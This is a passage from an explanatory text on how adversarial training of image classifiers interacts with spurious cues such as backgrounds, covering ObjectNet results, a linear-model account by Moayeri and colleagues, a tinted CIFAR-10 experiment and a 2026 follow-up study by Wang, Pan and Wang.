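The fifth benchmark was ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places and positions. Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy on it than their lower accuracy on ordinary images would predict. This did not happen on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions damage the object and background together. These results fit the explanation that adversarially trained networks rely more on backgrounds, although ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects.

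Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. Suppose an intended feature and an accidental one both usually equal the correct output, +1 or −1. An attacker who can change the input by an l2 distance of up to 0.5 can shift the model's output by up to 0.5 times the l2 norm of its weights. If the model puts a weight of 1 on the intended feature, the largest shift is 0.5. If it puts 0.5 on each feature, its usual output is the same but the largest shift is about 0.35, because the attacker has to spread the change over two features. Adversarial training therefore encourages the model to use the accidental feature too.

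With an l-infinity budget, the attacker can change both features by the full 0.5 at once, so splitting the weight between them doesn't help and the shift is still 0.5. If the accidental feature is larger, with values of +3 and −3, a weight of 0.17 gives it the same influence and the shift falls to 0.33.

This makes the result easier to reconcile with the account based on non-robust features. Adversarial training discourages a network from using patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. It does not discourage reliance on a conspicuous cue such as a lake, whose correlation with the label is accidental but which is hard to change within the perturbation budget.

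An accidental cue can protect a network from attack. Moayeri's group tinted most pictures in five CIFAR-10 classes red and most pictures in the other five green. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better ordinary ResNet-18s withstood attacks, as long as the test pictures had the same correlation. Removing such a cue could therefore lower robust accuracy on data from the original source but help where the correlation no longer holds.

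In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied a simpler procedure in which they train a linear classifier, perturb the training data to fool it, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They confirmed that the conflict often occurs, but found that l-infinity perturbations can reduce reliance on the accidental feature when its correlation with the label is moderate. The perturbations can also reduce reliance when the correlation is very strong, if the intended feature separates the classes more easily than the accidental one. Standard adversarial training gave similar results in their experiments, but all of their data were artificial, so they did not test whether the same conditions determine the outcome for photographs, where Moayeri's group found mixed results with l-infinity perturbations.
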